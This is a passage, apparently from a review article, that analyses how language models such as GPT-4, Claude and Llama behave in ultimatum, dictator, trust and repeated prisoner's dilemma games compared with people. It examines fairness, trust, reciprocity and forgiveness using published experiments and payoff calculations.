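DeepSeek-V3 gave more than people did as a dictator, but did not accept less than people did as a responder. If its gifts reflect a high β, its α must be well above GPT-4o's, so not all models combine a high β with a low α. Llama 2 13B does not fit the formula at all. It rejected every offer, including equal splits, but the formula's refusal threshold stays below one half however large α becomes. The extremely large α that Ross and colleagues obtained for it is therefore not a sign of extreme envy. The model either misunderstood the question, even though it passed the arithmetic test, or has a habit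 of answering "reject".

An altruist who weighs both players' payoffs equally would also behave in these two roles just like someone with a high β and an α of zero. GPT-4o's choices fitted altruism better in Dodivers and Rafai's multiplier test, so its gifts may reflect altruism rather than a dislike of being ahead.

An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that a model's giving and refusing may be linked. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity when the prompt described it as generous with its activity when the prompt described it as selfish, and added the difference to its activity while it played other games. Pushing the model towards generosity raised both its offers as a proposer and the smallest offer it would accept, and pushing it towards selfishness lowered both. The same push hardly changed its answers to numerical puzzles, so it did not simply make every number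 larger.

The result looks more like a pull towards equal division, which affects both roles, than like altruism, because an altruist who became more generous would have no reason to demand more as a responder. In the formula, this would mean that α and β rise and fall together in Llama, whereas GPT-4o's choices suggest that they can be far apart.

### Income or agreeableness

Low acceptance limits have two simpler explanations that do not involve fairness. The model may be maximising its income, since $1 is better than nothing, or training may have made it agreeable enough to accept whatever another party proposes.

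GPT-4o's minimum acceptable offer of exactly $1 suggests that it is maximising income rather than just being agreeable. An agreeable responder would have no reason to refuse $0, while $1 is the smallest whole-dollar offer that leaves a responder better off than refusing. But $1 is also the textbook answer, which a model could repeat without weighing the payoffs. In the dictator game, GPT-4o gives some of the $100 away, though an income maximiser would keep it all. This is evidence against income maximisation as the model's general aim.

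Wang and colleagues' persona results also make it less likely that the models have a settled aim. They assigned the models genders, ages, levels of education, ethnicities and occupations. These personas significantly changed the lowest offer the responder would accept in 29 of 56 comparisons, the highest rate for any player role they tested. A player determined to earn as much as possible would accept $1 whatever its persona.

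The best evidence for agreeableness comes from a different game in Affonso's study. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim a share of 100 tokens at the same time. Each gets what they claimed if the claims total 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. Anthropic's models claimed only 32 to 41%. Two players who each claim 41% leave 18 tokens unclaimed, so they earn less than if each had claimed half, and the split is no more equal. The low claims could reflect deference or just caution about overshooting. OpenAI's newest models claimed more.

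Agreeableness is at best a partial explanation, since Llama 2 13B was also a chat model trained to be helpful, yet it refused every offer. Whatever the cause, a model that accepts as little as $1 when bargaining for someone lets the other side keep nearly everything. Users might not object to a firmer model, since Niszczota and Antoniou found that people consider a refusal no less appropriate when a model makes it on a person's behalf.

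### Paying to punish on someone else's behalf

In third-party punishment, an observer sees one player divide money unfairly with another and can pay to reduce the unfair player's earnings. Because the observer lost nothing in the division, punishing shows a willingness to enforce fairness between other people, not a desire for revenge.

*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) compared five models with people in this role. Over 60 trials, Player 1 divided $30 with Player 2, and the observer either accepted the division or paid part of its own $10 to reduce Player 1's earnings to zero. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 punished at elevated rates, though each varied considerably from trial to trial.

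This is hard to square with the low α inferred above. With three players, the Fehr–Schmidt formula averages the gaps between the observer and each of the others. Suppose Player 1 keeps $25 and gives Player 2 $5, and that punishing costs the observer $3. Accepting leaves the observer $15 behind Player 1 and $5 ahead of Player 2:

U(accept) = 10 − 7.5α − 2.5β

Punishing leaves the observer with $7, Player 1 with nothing and Player 2 with $5:

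U(punish) = 7 − 4.5β

The observer punishes only if 7.5α is greater than 3 + 2β, so with β at 0.6, α would have to exceed 0.56. Even if punishing were free, α would have to exceed two thirds of β, because reducing Player 1's earnings to zero puts the observer ahead of both players. Someone who dislikes being ahead but not behind would not punish, and neither would an altruist or an income maximiser.

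GPT-4o accepted $1 out of $100 in one study and punished unfair divisions between others in another. The studies used different prompts, so the contrast is only suggestive, but no single pair of α and β produces both results. The observer's role might prompt the model to judge whether the division was fair, which models can readily do, whereas a responder also stands to receive money and has a well-known argument for taking it.

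In *Outraged AI* (2025), people and models each played 60 trials as the observer, and a computer set the cost of punishing at random between 0 and 9 points. They reported their emotions after seeing the division and again after choosing. The paper concludes, in its full title, that models "prioritise emotion over cost". Emotion here means the feeling a model reports in its answer, which may be a description of how an indignant person would feel.

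Models cannot spend their points, so their weak response to the price of punishing is unsurprising. But they lose just as little by refusing an offer in the ultimatum game, where turning down $10 out of $100 takes $90 from the proposer. If models punish on behalf of others because their points have no real value, the lack of real stakes cannot also explain why they so rarely refuse bad offers made to themselves.

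## Trust and repayment in the trust game

In the trust game, the trustee's repayment tests whether a model rewards generosity, which it may do even if it rarely refuses unfair offers. The investor's choice tests whether a model will let its earnings depend on a stranger, which the dictator and ultimatum games do not test. Both measures need controls, because either player may simply be generous.

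### Separating trust, generosity and risk

Suppose an investor starts with $10 and sends x dollars, and the trustee returns a share r of the tripled sum. The investor ends with

10 − x + 3rx = 10 + x(3r − 1)

When r is one third, the last term is zero, so the investor ends with $10 whatever they sent. At the human average of 37%, each dollar sent earns about 11 cents, and at 25% it loses 25 cents. An investor who cared only about average earnings would send everything if they expected more than a third back and nothing if they expected less. Anyone who sends $5 must also care about something else, such as caution or generosity.

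Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, ran three games with different people in each to measure how much of the money investors send reflects trust. In the ordinary trust game, 32 investors sent $5.97 on average. In a dictator game with the same tripling, where the recipient could return nothing, 30 people sent $3.63 on average. Cox attributes the $2.34 difference to trust, because the dictators had no hope of repayment. Inequity aversion can't explain the dictators' gifts, because both players started with $10 and any gift left the dictator with less than the recipient.

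For repayment, Cox ran the dictator-game control with a third group, whose starting balances matched those in the trust game after the investor's move. The second players passed on $2.06, while trustees in the trust game returned $4.94, so positive reciprocity accounts for $2.88. The evidence for reciprocity is weaker than for trust. One of Cox's tests found no significant difference in repayment. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated the design with workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs and again found trust, but not reciprocity.

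Investing is also a gamble, which some people dislike. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*, therefore asked investors for the lowest chance of a trustworthy partner at which they would take the risk. If the investor doesn't trust the trustee, each player gets 10 points. If the investor does, the trustee either gives each player 15 points or takes 22 and leaves the investor 8. With a chance p of a trustworthy partner, trusting earns the investor an average of 15p + 8(1 − p) points, which equals the 10 points from not trusting when p is 2/7, or about 29%. Investors answer before they learn how many trustees are trustworthy, so their answers reflect how they feel about the risk, not how honest they think people are.

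*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) asked people in six countries what chance of a good outcome they would want before taking the risk, using a random device as the control. On average, they wanted about 55% when a second player decided the outcome, 40% when a device decided and a second player shared in the payoffs, and 45% when a device decided and no second player shared in them. Bohnet and colleagues call the 15-point gap between the first two figures betrayal aversion, a dislike of losing through another person's choice. It was largest in Oman and the United States, and it was not significant in Brazil or China. The difference between the risk-neutral 29% and 45% is ordinary risk aversion.

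### How much models invest

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of models as investors. It covered GPT-4, several GPT-3.5 versions and smaller open models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. The models played as 53 personas written by GPT-4, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. Before choosing, a model had to write out the persona's beliefs, desires and intentions. The models played six games, including the ordinary trust game, the tripled dictator game and versions of Bohnet and Zeckhauser's games.

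Almost every model sent money. Most GPT-4 personas sent more than the human average of $5.97, while most GPT-3.5 personas sent less. GPT-4 sent $6.90 in the trust game and $6.30 in the tripled dictator game, where repayment was impossible. Xie and colleagues treat this as a match with people, who also sent more when repayment was possible, but the difference was $2.34 for people and only $0.60 for GPT-4. Smaller models such as Llama 2 13B did not send more in the trust game.

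As a dictator, GPT-4 gives an amount that leaves it with $3.70 and the other player with at least $18.90. A dictator who wanted equal amounts would have given at most $2.50, so inequity aversion cannot explain the gift. Altruism could, which fits Dodivers and Rafai's findings for GPT-4o when they varied the multiplier. However, generosity does not always lead to investment. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B gives freely but invests little.

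GPT-4 came closer to people in its response to risk. Xie and colleagues told each persona the probability that its partner was trustworthy and counted how many personas trusted. More GPT-4 personas trusted as the probability rose, and their curve was closer to the human one than any other model's. Vicuna-13B's personas did not show this increase in trust. In another pair of games, the chance of a good outcome was 46% in both, but it depended on a person in one and on a gamble in the other. Of the GPT-4 personas, 72% relied on the person and 21% took the gamble, compared with 54% and 29% of people.

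This human preference for relying on a person conflicts with betrayal aversion, so the human benchmark depends on the design. GPT-4's stronger preference for the person could again reflect altruism, because the gamble paid nobody else.

The study gives limited evidence about GPT-4's own inclinations. GPT-4 was portraying invented people, so the results may measure its skill at portrayal. Xie and colleagues also used the beliefs and desires it wrote down as evidence that it was not choosing amounts at random. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects that a model's written reasons are unreliable evidence of why it acted, citing research in which explanations did not match decisions.

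A more direct test of trust is whether a model stops investing when the money doesn't come back. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had models invest for ten rounds with a program that always returned 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled sum. Each round began with a new $10. The prompt included the average repayment so far, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to be helpful, maximise profit or seek risk. An investor who knew the program's rule could finish with at most $100, $150 or $300, respectively.

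When the prompt told them to maximise profit, OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini barely invested. Against the program that returned half, both earned 67% of the maximum, which is what an investor gets by keeping all $10 in every round. In one explanation, o1-mini reasoned that the trustee would keep everything because this was a "one-shot game", although the game had ten rounds. DeepSeek-R1 considered sending a small amount first and raising it if the trustee repaid. It earned 90% of the maximum against the program that returned half and 93% against the one that returned nothing, where it lost about $7 in total.

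When the prompt told it to be helpful, o3-mini earned at least 92% of the maximum against all three programs. It could evidently learn whom to trust, but it didn't do so when told to maximise profit. These runs also show that most models were not investing out of pure altruism. An altruist might keep sending money to a trustee who returned nothing, because the trustee still receives three dollars for every dollar sent. Most of the models gave up only $4 to $10 of their $100 to this trustee, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up about $36.

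### How much models repay

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested models as both investor and trustee. Between November 2023 and January 2024, the researchers typed the games into the public chat pages of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini). In the condition described here, the models had no persona. Both players started with 12 points. The investor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12, and any points sent were tripled. The human data came from 82 women who had played the same games in an experiment on testosterone.

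Ou and colleagues measure repayment as a share of everything the trustee holds, including the trustee's own 12 points, which changes the share at which the investor breaks even. A trustee who receives 12 points after a transfer of 4 holds 24, so the investor breaks even if the trustee returns 4, or 17%. For transfers of 8 and 12, the break-even shares are 22% and 25%.

| Player | Sent, single game | Returned, single game | Sent, first of six rounds | Returned, first of six rounds |
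|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 50% | 17% | Over 60% | 34% |
| ChatGPT-4 | About 50% | 32% | About 50% | 51% |
| Claude | About 50% | 23% | Over 60% | 21% |
| Bard | About 50% | About 27% | About 50% | About 17% |

In the single game, the models sent about as much as people did but repaid more. If the investor sends the average of 6 points, the trustee holds 30. Human trustees, who returned 17% of what they held, would then send back 5.1 points, a small loss for the investor, while ChatGPT-4 would send back 9.6.

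The gap between models and people widened when the same pair played six rounds instead of one. People doubled the share they returned, which makes sense because good repayment in round one encourages the investor to send more later. Claude's share hardly changed and Bard's fell, so an investor who would have profited from Bard in a single game probably lost money in the first round of the longer one. ChatGPT-4 returned more, but it sent no more as an investor.

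In later rounds, human players responded more strongly to their partners than the models did. When a human trustee returned 10 percentage points more, the investor sent about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard showed no significant response as investors, and Claude sent about 2 points less. When the investor sent 10 points more, human trustees returned about 3 points more, compared with 1 point for Claude and 0.3 or less for the other two. ChatGPT-4's high repayment was therefore generous but not very reciprocal, since it depended little on how much the investor sent. The models' small responses also varied between versions of the game. For example, Bard returned less after larger transfers when a die roll could end the game after any round.

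The way Ou and colleagues collected the data may have weakened the models' responses. Each model played both sides in the same chat, so it had no independent partner. Each chat contained 30 single games, so the 600 to 700 games per model came from only about 20 chats. The study also didn't include Cox's repayment control, so its single-game results can't separate reciprocity from unconditional generosity.

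### What models expect trustees to repay

An investor's decision depends partly on how much they expect to get back. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured this expectation in 20 models with a method called iterated in-context learning. A model repeatedly learns from a few examples in its prompt, and each answer determines the next set.

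1. A program picks a starting rate of repayment between 10% and 90%.
2. It invents five pairs of players whose investors send $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. These amounts triple to $75 in total, and each dollar has a chance of coming back equal to the current rate.
3. The model reads the five results. The prompt asks it to imagine that it is a behavioural economics researcher and to predict, with a single number, what share a new trustee will return.
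4. The program discards the old pairs, takes the prediction as the new rate and goes back to step 2.

Yan and colleagues ran this loop 30 times from each of nine starting rates, with 30 rounds per run. The starting rate stops mattering because each prediction combines the examples with the model's own expectation. Suppose a model behaves as if it had already seen trustees return $10 out of $25, or 40%. If the program starts at 80%, the model sees examples in which trustees return about $60 out of $75. Combining the two gives $70 out of $100, so it predicts 70%. The next examples reflect that 70%, and the prediction drops to 62.5%, then to about 57%. After ten rounds it is about 42%, because each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 40%. The predictions of all 20 models settled, typically within 20 rounds.

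The method recovers the average of an expectation better than its spread. In the example, the model's expectation of the rate has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the model reports its best estimate in every round, the final predictions have a standard deviation of only about 6 points.

GPT-4.1's expectations of how much trustees would return came closest to the human data, which have a mean of 37.2% and a standard deviation of 11.4 points. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected trustees to return less than people do, and the predictions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B formed two separate clusters. The human figures come from Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, where the standard deviation measures variation between experiments. Individuals vary much more. In Cox's trust game, 9 of the 26 trustees who received money returned nothing. GPT-4.1 may also have learned the average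 from published research, and the request to think like a behavioural economist would encourage it to use that research.

Yan and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions of what other people repay are connected to what it repays itself, and report the result for GPT-4.1 only. GPT-4.1 read about one earlier pair, then played the trustee and decided how much to return. The researchers predicted its decision by combining that one example with a prior expectation, as in the calculation above. The typical error was 11.9 percentage points with GPT-4.1's own expectation as the prior, 12.7 with the human distribution and 16.1 with a prior that treated all rates as equally likely.

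GPT-4.1's own expectation therefore improves on the human one by less than a point. Even the version with no information about the model correlated at 0.79 with GPT-4.1's decisions, compared with 0.82 for the version that used its own expectation. The prior is the same in every trial, so this correlation must come from the example GPT-4.1 had just read. Its repayments seem to follow what another trustee did, which is closer to conformity than to reciprocity towards the investor.

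GPT-4.1's expected repayment also varied with the investor's identity, ranging from 30% to 45% across prompts that described the investor as a doctor, an AI or a public figure such as Elon Musk or Malala Yousafzai. An investor repaid 30% would lose money. Among a separate set of invented personas, a reputation for kindness raised the expected share by 16 percentage points, while competence alone raised it by less than 2.

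### Whom models trust

Models also adjust their investments to the trustee and the stakes. Most of the models in Xie and colleagues' study sent more to a human trustee than to an AI agent. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models entrusted a larger share of their money to each other when the stakes were lower. Neither result shows how much the investments depended on the repayment the models expected and how much on their attitude to the trustee.

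In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on invented articles and reports about the users of AI assistants. The texts for the prosocial copies described users as mostly wanting to help others, and those for the antisocial copies described them as mostly wanting to exploit others. Each copy then decided how much of $10 to send and, in a separate request, predicted how much it would get back if it sent everything.

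When the trustee was an AI-assistant user with ten fair exchanges on record, both kinds of copy expected about $15 back. That would be a good investment, but the antisocial copies sent only $3.70, while the prosocial copies sent about $8.60. Their expectations were too similar to explain this gap. Generosity may explain part of it. In the tripled dictator game, the prosocial copies gave AI-assistant users more on average, although the antisocial copies' gifts varied considerably between training runs.

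Kumar and colleagues also replaced the trustee's decision with a random device, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser had done with people. The device had the same repayment record, and the other player still received whatever it did not return, so the risk and the benefit to the other player looked the same. After ten exchanges with poor repayment, the antisocial copies sent $0.08 when a person decided the repayment and $7.19 when the device did, which resembles an extreme form of betrayal aversion. The prosocial copies sent $4.30 and $5.40, a much smaller gap.

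The pattern partly held in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, where antisocial copies sent $1.50 to a person with a poor record and $3.50 when the device decided. When the device decided, antisocial copies sent more than prosocial ones in Qwen but less in OLMo.

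## Retaliation and forgiveness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In Ou and colleagues' trust games, models repaid generously, but their repayments hardly depended on how much the investor had sent. The repeated prisoner's dilemma tests more directly whether models respond to the other player's behavior, because in every round after the first each player can react to the other's last move. A conditional cooperator cooperates after the other player has cooperated and defects after the other has defected.

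A player's rate of cooperation after the other player cooperates is evidence of reciprocity only when compared with the forgiveness rate, which is the rate of cooperation after the other player defects. A player who cooperates after 95% of cooperative moves is a reciprocator if the forgiveness rate is 5%, but an unconditional cooperator if it is also 95%.

The best-known claim about models in this game is that they do not forgive, which comes from experiments on GPT-4.

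### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. They started with more than a thousand ten-round games of many types, and scored each model by the share of the maximum possible points it earned. GPT-4 had the highest score both overall (0.854) and in games resembling the prisoner's dilemma (0.871).

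They then looked closely at one prisoner's dilemma. Both players got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator 0. The prompt gave these rules, the length of the game (ten rounds), and the earlier moves and points, with the two options labeled F and J. The temperature was 0. The model answered with a single token (a word or part of one), so it could not reason in writing before choosing.

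The models played one another and three scripts. One script always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Akata and colleagues included the last script to see whether a model would rebuild trust with a partner that had defected once. Against this script, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine.

GPT-4 treated text-davinci-003 in much the same way. The published scores and defection rates fit only one combination of outcomes, in which both players cooperated once, both defected once, text-davinci-003 defected alone once, and GPT-4 defected alone in the other seven rounds. GPT-4 finished with 83 points and text-davinci-003 with 23. GPT-4 cooperated in every round with partners that never defected, including a copy of itself.

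Akata and colleagues varied the prompt to check whether its wording caused the main result. They changed the order and names of the options, paid out in points, dollars or coins, added cover stories and explicit goals, made the game longer, and described the payoffs in words. In the published comparison of labels and currencies, both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds in all but two combinations, both of which used coins. These checks matter because the main result rests on very little data. Repeated runs at temperature 0 are nearly identical, and the reported defection rates are all multiples of 10%, as they would be if each came from a single ten-round game.

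### A grudge or a profit

Defecting to the end was also the most profitable response to this partner, so GPT-4's behaviour was not necessarily a grudge. After round one, in which GPT-4 got 0 and the script got 10, the script cooperated in the remaining nine rounds whatever GPT-4 did.

| GPT-4's choice in rounds 2 to 10 | GPT-4's total | Partner's total | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect every time | 90 | 10 | 100 |
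| Cooperate every time | 72 | 82 | 154 |

A player who cares only about its own points defects to gain an extra 18, even though this lowers the partner's total by 72, and so does a player who holds a grudge. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 did not put the joint total first, but it cannot distinguish revenge from maximizing its own points. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that defection can be the best choice here and that it is the equilibrium in a game of known length.

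GPT-4's other games partly support each reading. Against the script that always cooperated, GPT-4 never defected and earned 80 points. It could have earned 100 by defecting throughout, and Claude 2 earned 98 against the same script. From round two onward, this script behaves identically to the one that defected once, yet GPT-4 exploited only the one that had defected, which favours the grudge reading.

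But GPT-4 never defected against the friendlier script, so it may have had no evidence that it could exploit it. Against the other script, GPT-4 defected in round two, possibly in retaliation, and the script did not punish it. From round three on, the history in the prompt showed a partner that cooperated even when GPT-4 defected, so profit alone would explain its later choices.

Akata and colleagues also told GPT-4 beforehand that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which earns 95 points, the highest possible score against this partner. This looks like profit-seeking, but GPT-4 may also have been retaliating for the defection it was told to expect. Telling GPT-4 that its partner would always cooperate would rule out retaliation and leave only the profit motive.

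When told that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again after the defection. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had seen the same effect in people playing games with no fixed end. The payoffs were unchanged, so GPT-4 seems to respond to whether a defection looks deliberate as well as to how many points it loses. GPT-4 could also have taken the statement as a hint that the experimenter wanted forgiveness.

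Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in round one and then copies the other player's previous move, is a better opponent for separating the two motives. A model that cooperates in round one gets 0. If it keeps cooperating, it earns 8 in each of the other nine rounds, 72 in total. If it defects from round two onward, it earns 10 once and then 5 in each of the last eight rounds, 50 in total. The most it can earn after cooperating in round one is 74, by cooperating through round nine and defecting in round ten.

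Against suspicious tit-for-tat, a profit-seeker who understands the opponent's strategy cooperates in rounds two to nine, while a player with a grudge gives up at least 22 points to keep punishing. Affonso included this strategy among his 13 scripted opponents, but his published reciprocity rates combine the results for all of them.

### People against GPT-4

Akata and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 a better partner by asking it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. The idea came from Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players score only if they pick the same option, but each prefers a different one. A fair solution is to take turns. When its partner alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, although it could predict the alternation from round five. It began taking turns when it had to state its prediction first.

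In an online experiment, 195 people then played ten rounds of each game against GPT-4. One group faced the ordinary version and the other the version that predicted first. The researchers told participants that they might be playing a person or an artificial agent. Participants earned one cent per point on top of a fixed payment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated slightly more often when GPT-4 predicted first. The data were about six times as likely if the prompt had an effect as if it had none (Bayes factor 6.5). Participants did not earn more points, however, and the Bayes factor of 0.2 favoured no difference by about five to one. The gains were clearer in Battle of the Sexes, where participants scored higher. They were also more likely to think that the predicting version was human.

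The joint cooperation rate does not show whether GPT-4 became more forgiving. It could rise because GPT-4 resumed cooperating after a participant defected, or because fewer games included a defection.

### Random opponents over a hundred rounds

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) described some models as forgiving. They tested Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability between 0 and 1. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds at each probability. In the system prompt, they told the model to get the most points it could in the long run.

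Before the main experiment, Fontana and colleagues quizzed the models on the rules, the past moves and the running totals. They revised the prompt until Llama 2 answered well, and all three models then answered most questions with 80 to 100% accuracy.

The models began to cooperate at different points:

- Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time. Its cooperation rose most steeply when the opponent cooperated 60 to 70% of the time, and above 70% its play most resembled unconditional cooperation.
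- GPT-3.5 changed more gradually, starting when the opponent cooperated about 20% of the time. It cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds with mostly hostile opponents and never reached full cooperation, even with an opponent that never defected.
- Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds with every opponent that defected at all, and in nearly all rounds with one that never did.

A random opponent's moves do not depend on what the model does, so cooperating cannot make the opponent more likely to cooperate later. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, cooperating with an opponent that cooperates 70% of the time earns an average of 2.1 points a round, while defecting earns 3.8. A model following the instruction to maximise points should therefore have defected against all of these opponents, including the one that always cooperated. Llama 2 scored fewer points by forgiving, and it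 is unclear whether it was generous or had misjudged the opponent.

Llama 3's results look more like grim trigger than the exploitation Fontana and colleagues describe, and their statistical comparison also matched it to grim trigger. A grim-trigger player facing an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time cooperates for about ten rounds on average, until the opponent first defects, and never afterward. Its cooperation rate over 100 rounds is therefore about 10%, or about 20% if the opponent cooperates 95% of the time. Both figures fit Llama 3's ceiling of 30%. Llama 3 cooperated only with the opponent that never defected, which is the one an exploitative player would have taken the most from.

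Llama 3 thus resembles GPT-4, which also cooperated fully until a partner defected. The claim that models do not forgive is true of these two models, only partly true of GPT-3.5, and false of Llama 2.

In a preliminary test by Fontana and colleagues, Llama 2 appeared to forgive an opponent that always defected, probably because it had difficulty using a long prompt. The model stopped cooperating within five to ten rounds. When the prompt contained the full history of the game, it soon began cooperating again and was cooperating in every round after about round 50. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The researchers therefore showed the models ten rounds of history in the main experiment.

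In Akata and colleagues' study, Llama 2 70B cooperated in all ten rounds, even against a script that always defected. It had to answer with one token, and a model that always names the same letter would give the same result. The later study used the same chat model, so the constant cooperation in the earlier one probably came from the one-token format.

*Nicer Than Humans* bases the claim in its title on an indirect comparison between language models and people. Fontana and colleagues took the human results from earlier experiments, in which people often defected in every round when the rewards for cooperating were low or the game was likely to end soon. They treated playing against random opponents that defect often as a similarly hostile setting. But people never played these opponents, and a person might respond differently to a hostile partner than to a short game.

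Fontana and colleagues also measure forgiveness differently from most researchers. They count how often a player resumes cooperating when an opponent who has defected starts cooperating again. Tit-for-tat is forgiving by this measure, but grim trigger is not.

### Conditional cooperation in newer models

Affonso calculated both rates for all 25 of his models. The table shows a selection, with the number of choices behind each forgiveness rate.

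| Player | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Choices after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, for comparison | 100% | 0% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 179 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 1,875 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 181 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 195 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 1,726 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 248 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1,208 |
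| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 1,957 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2,359 |

Most of these models reciprocate. Claude Opus 4.6 is closest to tit-for-tat and is far more responsive than Claude 2, which defected in 80 to 90% of rounds against every opponent in Akata and colleagues' study. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperates with anyone. It forgives less often than Opus 4.6, but it would be odd to call it unforgiving, since it defects almost as often against cooperative partners.

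*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, the study of the collective-risk game, found that models can also cooperate while taking little account of what the other players do. Such a model would have a high rate of cooperation after its partner cooperates, without reciprocating at all.

Llama 3.3 70B seems to reward defection, since it cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso calls this pattern anti-reciprocal and points out that an opponent could exploit it. However, the rates combine ten cooperation games, and combining games can create a false pattern. Only four of the ten are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the others include sharing a common resource and paying into a common fund.

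A model that ignores its opponents could still have cooperation rates much like Llama 3.3's when results are combined across games. Suppose it cooperates 10% of the time in one game, where its opponents cooperate 80% of the time, and 30% in another, where they cooperate 30% of the time. If it plays both games equally often, most of the cooperation it meets comes from the game in which it rarely cooperates. Its combined cooperation rates are then about 15% after cooperation and 26% after defection. Separate rates for each game would show whether Llama 3.3 really rewards defection.

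The forgiveness rates also depend on the opponents. Affonso's scripted opponents include always-defect, and continuing to cooperate with it is a mistake. A sensible player would rarely forgive that opponent and would more often forgive partners who return to cooperation.

### Whether 4.5% is forgiveness

Affonso describes the Claude models' forgiveness rates of about 4 to 9% as moderate, and argues that this much forgiveness keeps a single defection from locking both players into mutual defection. He calls models that reciprocate but forgive less than 3% of defections grudge-holders. He places the three Gemini 3 models in this group and compares their play to grim trigger.

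The difference between the groups is small for some models. Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 8 of 179 choices after a defection, and Gemini 3 Pro in about 5 of 181. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 2 to 9% for Opus 4.6 and 1 to 6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The intervals treat choices within a game as independent, which they are not, so the true uncertainty is larger. GPT-4.1 is also below Affonso's 3% line, yet he lists it with the Claude models. Gemini 3 Flash (about 6 of 1,875) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (about 1 of 243) clearly forgive less than Opus 4.6.

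A more serious problem with the 3% rule is that it would count tit-for-tat, which has a forgiveness rate of zero, as a grudge-holder. Tit-for-tat differs from grim trigger only in how it responds when an opponent resumes cooperating, and Affonso's two rates do not isolate these cases.

Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after 83.6% of its opponents' cooperative moves, which suggests that it often resumes cooperating. The Gemini 3 models tend to defect in the last round of a ten-round game, which is one of the nine rounds in which a player can respond to an earlier move. An otherwise perfect tit-for-tat player that always defected in the last round would cooperate after about eight ninths, or 89%, of cooperative moves if its opponents cooperated equally often in every round. Gemini 3 Flash's rate is not far below this, so it probably engages in lasting retaliation less often than the label implies.

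Opus 4.6's 4.5% is also too low to repair much in a ten-round game. Take two copies that are both defecting, and assume that each has a 4.5% chance of cooperating in the next round. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.955² ≈ 8.8%

On average, the pair would wait about 11 rounds for a single cooperative move, which is longer than the whole game. The other player would defect against that move, so it would not immediately restore cooperation. At Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 0.3%, the average wait would be about 170 rounds.

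A reciprocator could afford to forgive far more in a long game. Suppose a player always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a fraction q of defections, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An opponent who cooperates every time earns 3 a round. One who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 in the rounds when it defects and an average of 3q in the rounds when it cooperates, for an average of

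(5 + 3q) / 2

Suppose a player always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages (5 + 3q)/2 a round, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation only if q is above 1/3. An opponent who always defects earns 1 + 4q a round, which is more than 3 only if q is above 1/2. The player can therefore forgive up to a third of defections without making it profitable to defect. GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek-R1 are both below this limit, forgiving 18.3% and 22.8% of defections. But both models also cooperate much less reliably after cooperation, so their leniency may partly reflect inconsistent play.

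Inconsistency could also explain why Opus 4.6 cooperated after 4.5% of its partners' defections. The model failed to cooperate after 7.2% of its partners' cooperative moves, and anyone who interprets the first figure as mercy should interpret the second as betrayal. A simpler description is that Opus 4.6 plays tit-for-tat with occasional departures in both directions, as one might expect at a temperature of 1.0. Its 4.5% "forgiveness rate" is therefore weak evidence of a forgiving disposition.

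### Misreading tit-for-tat

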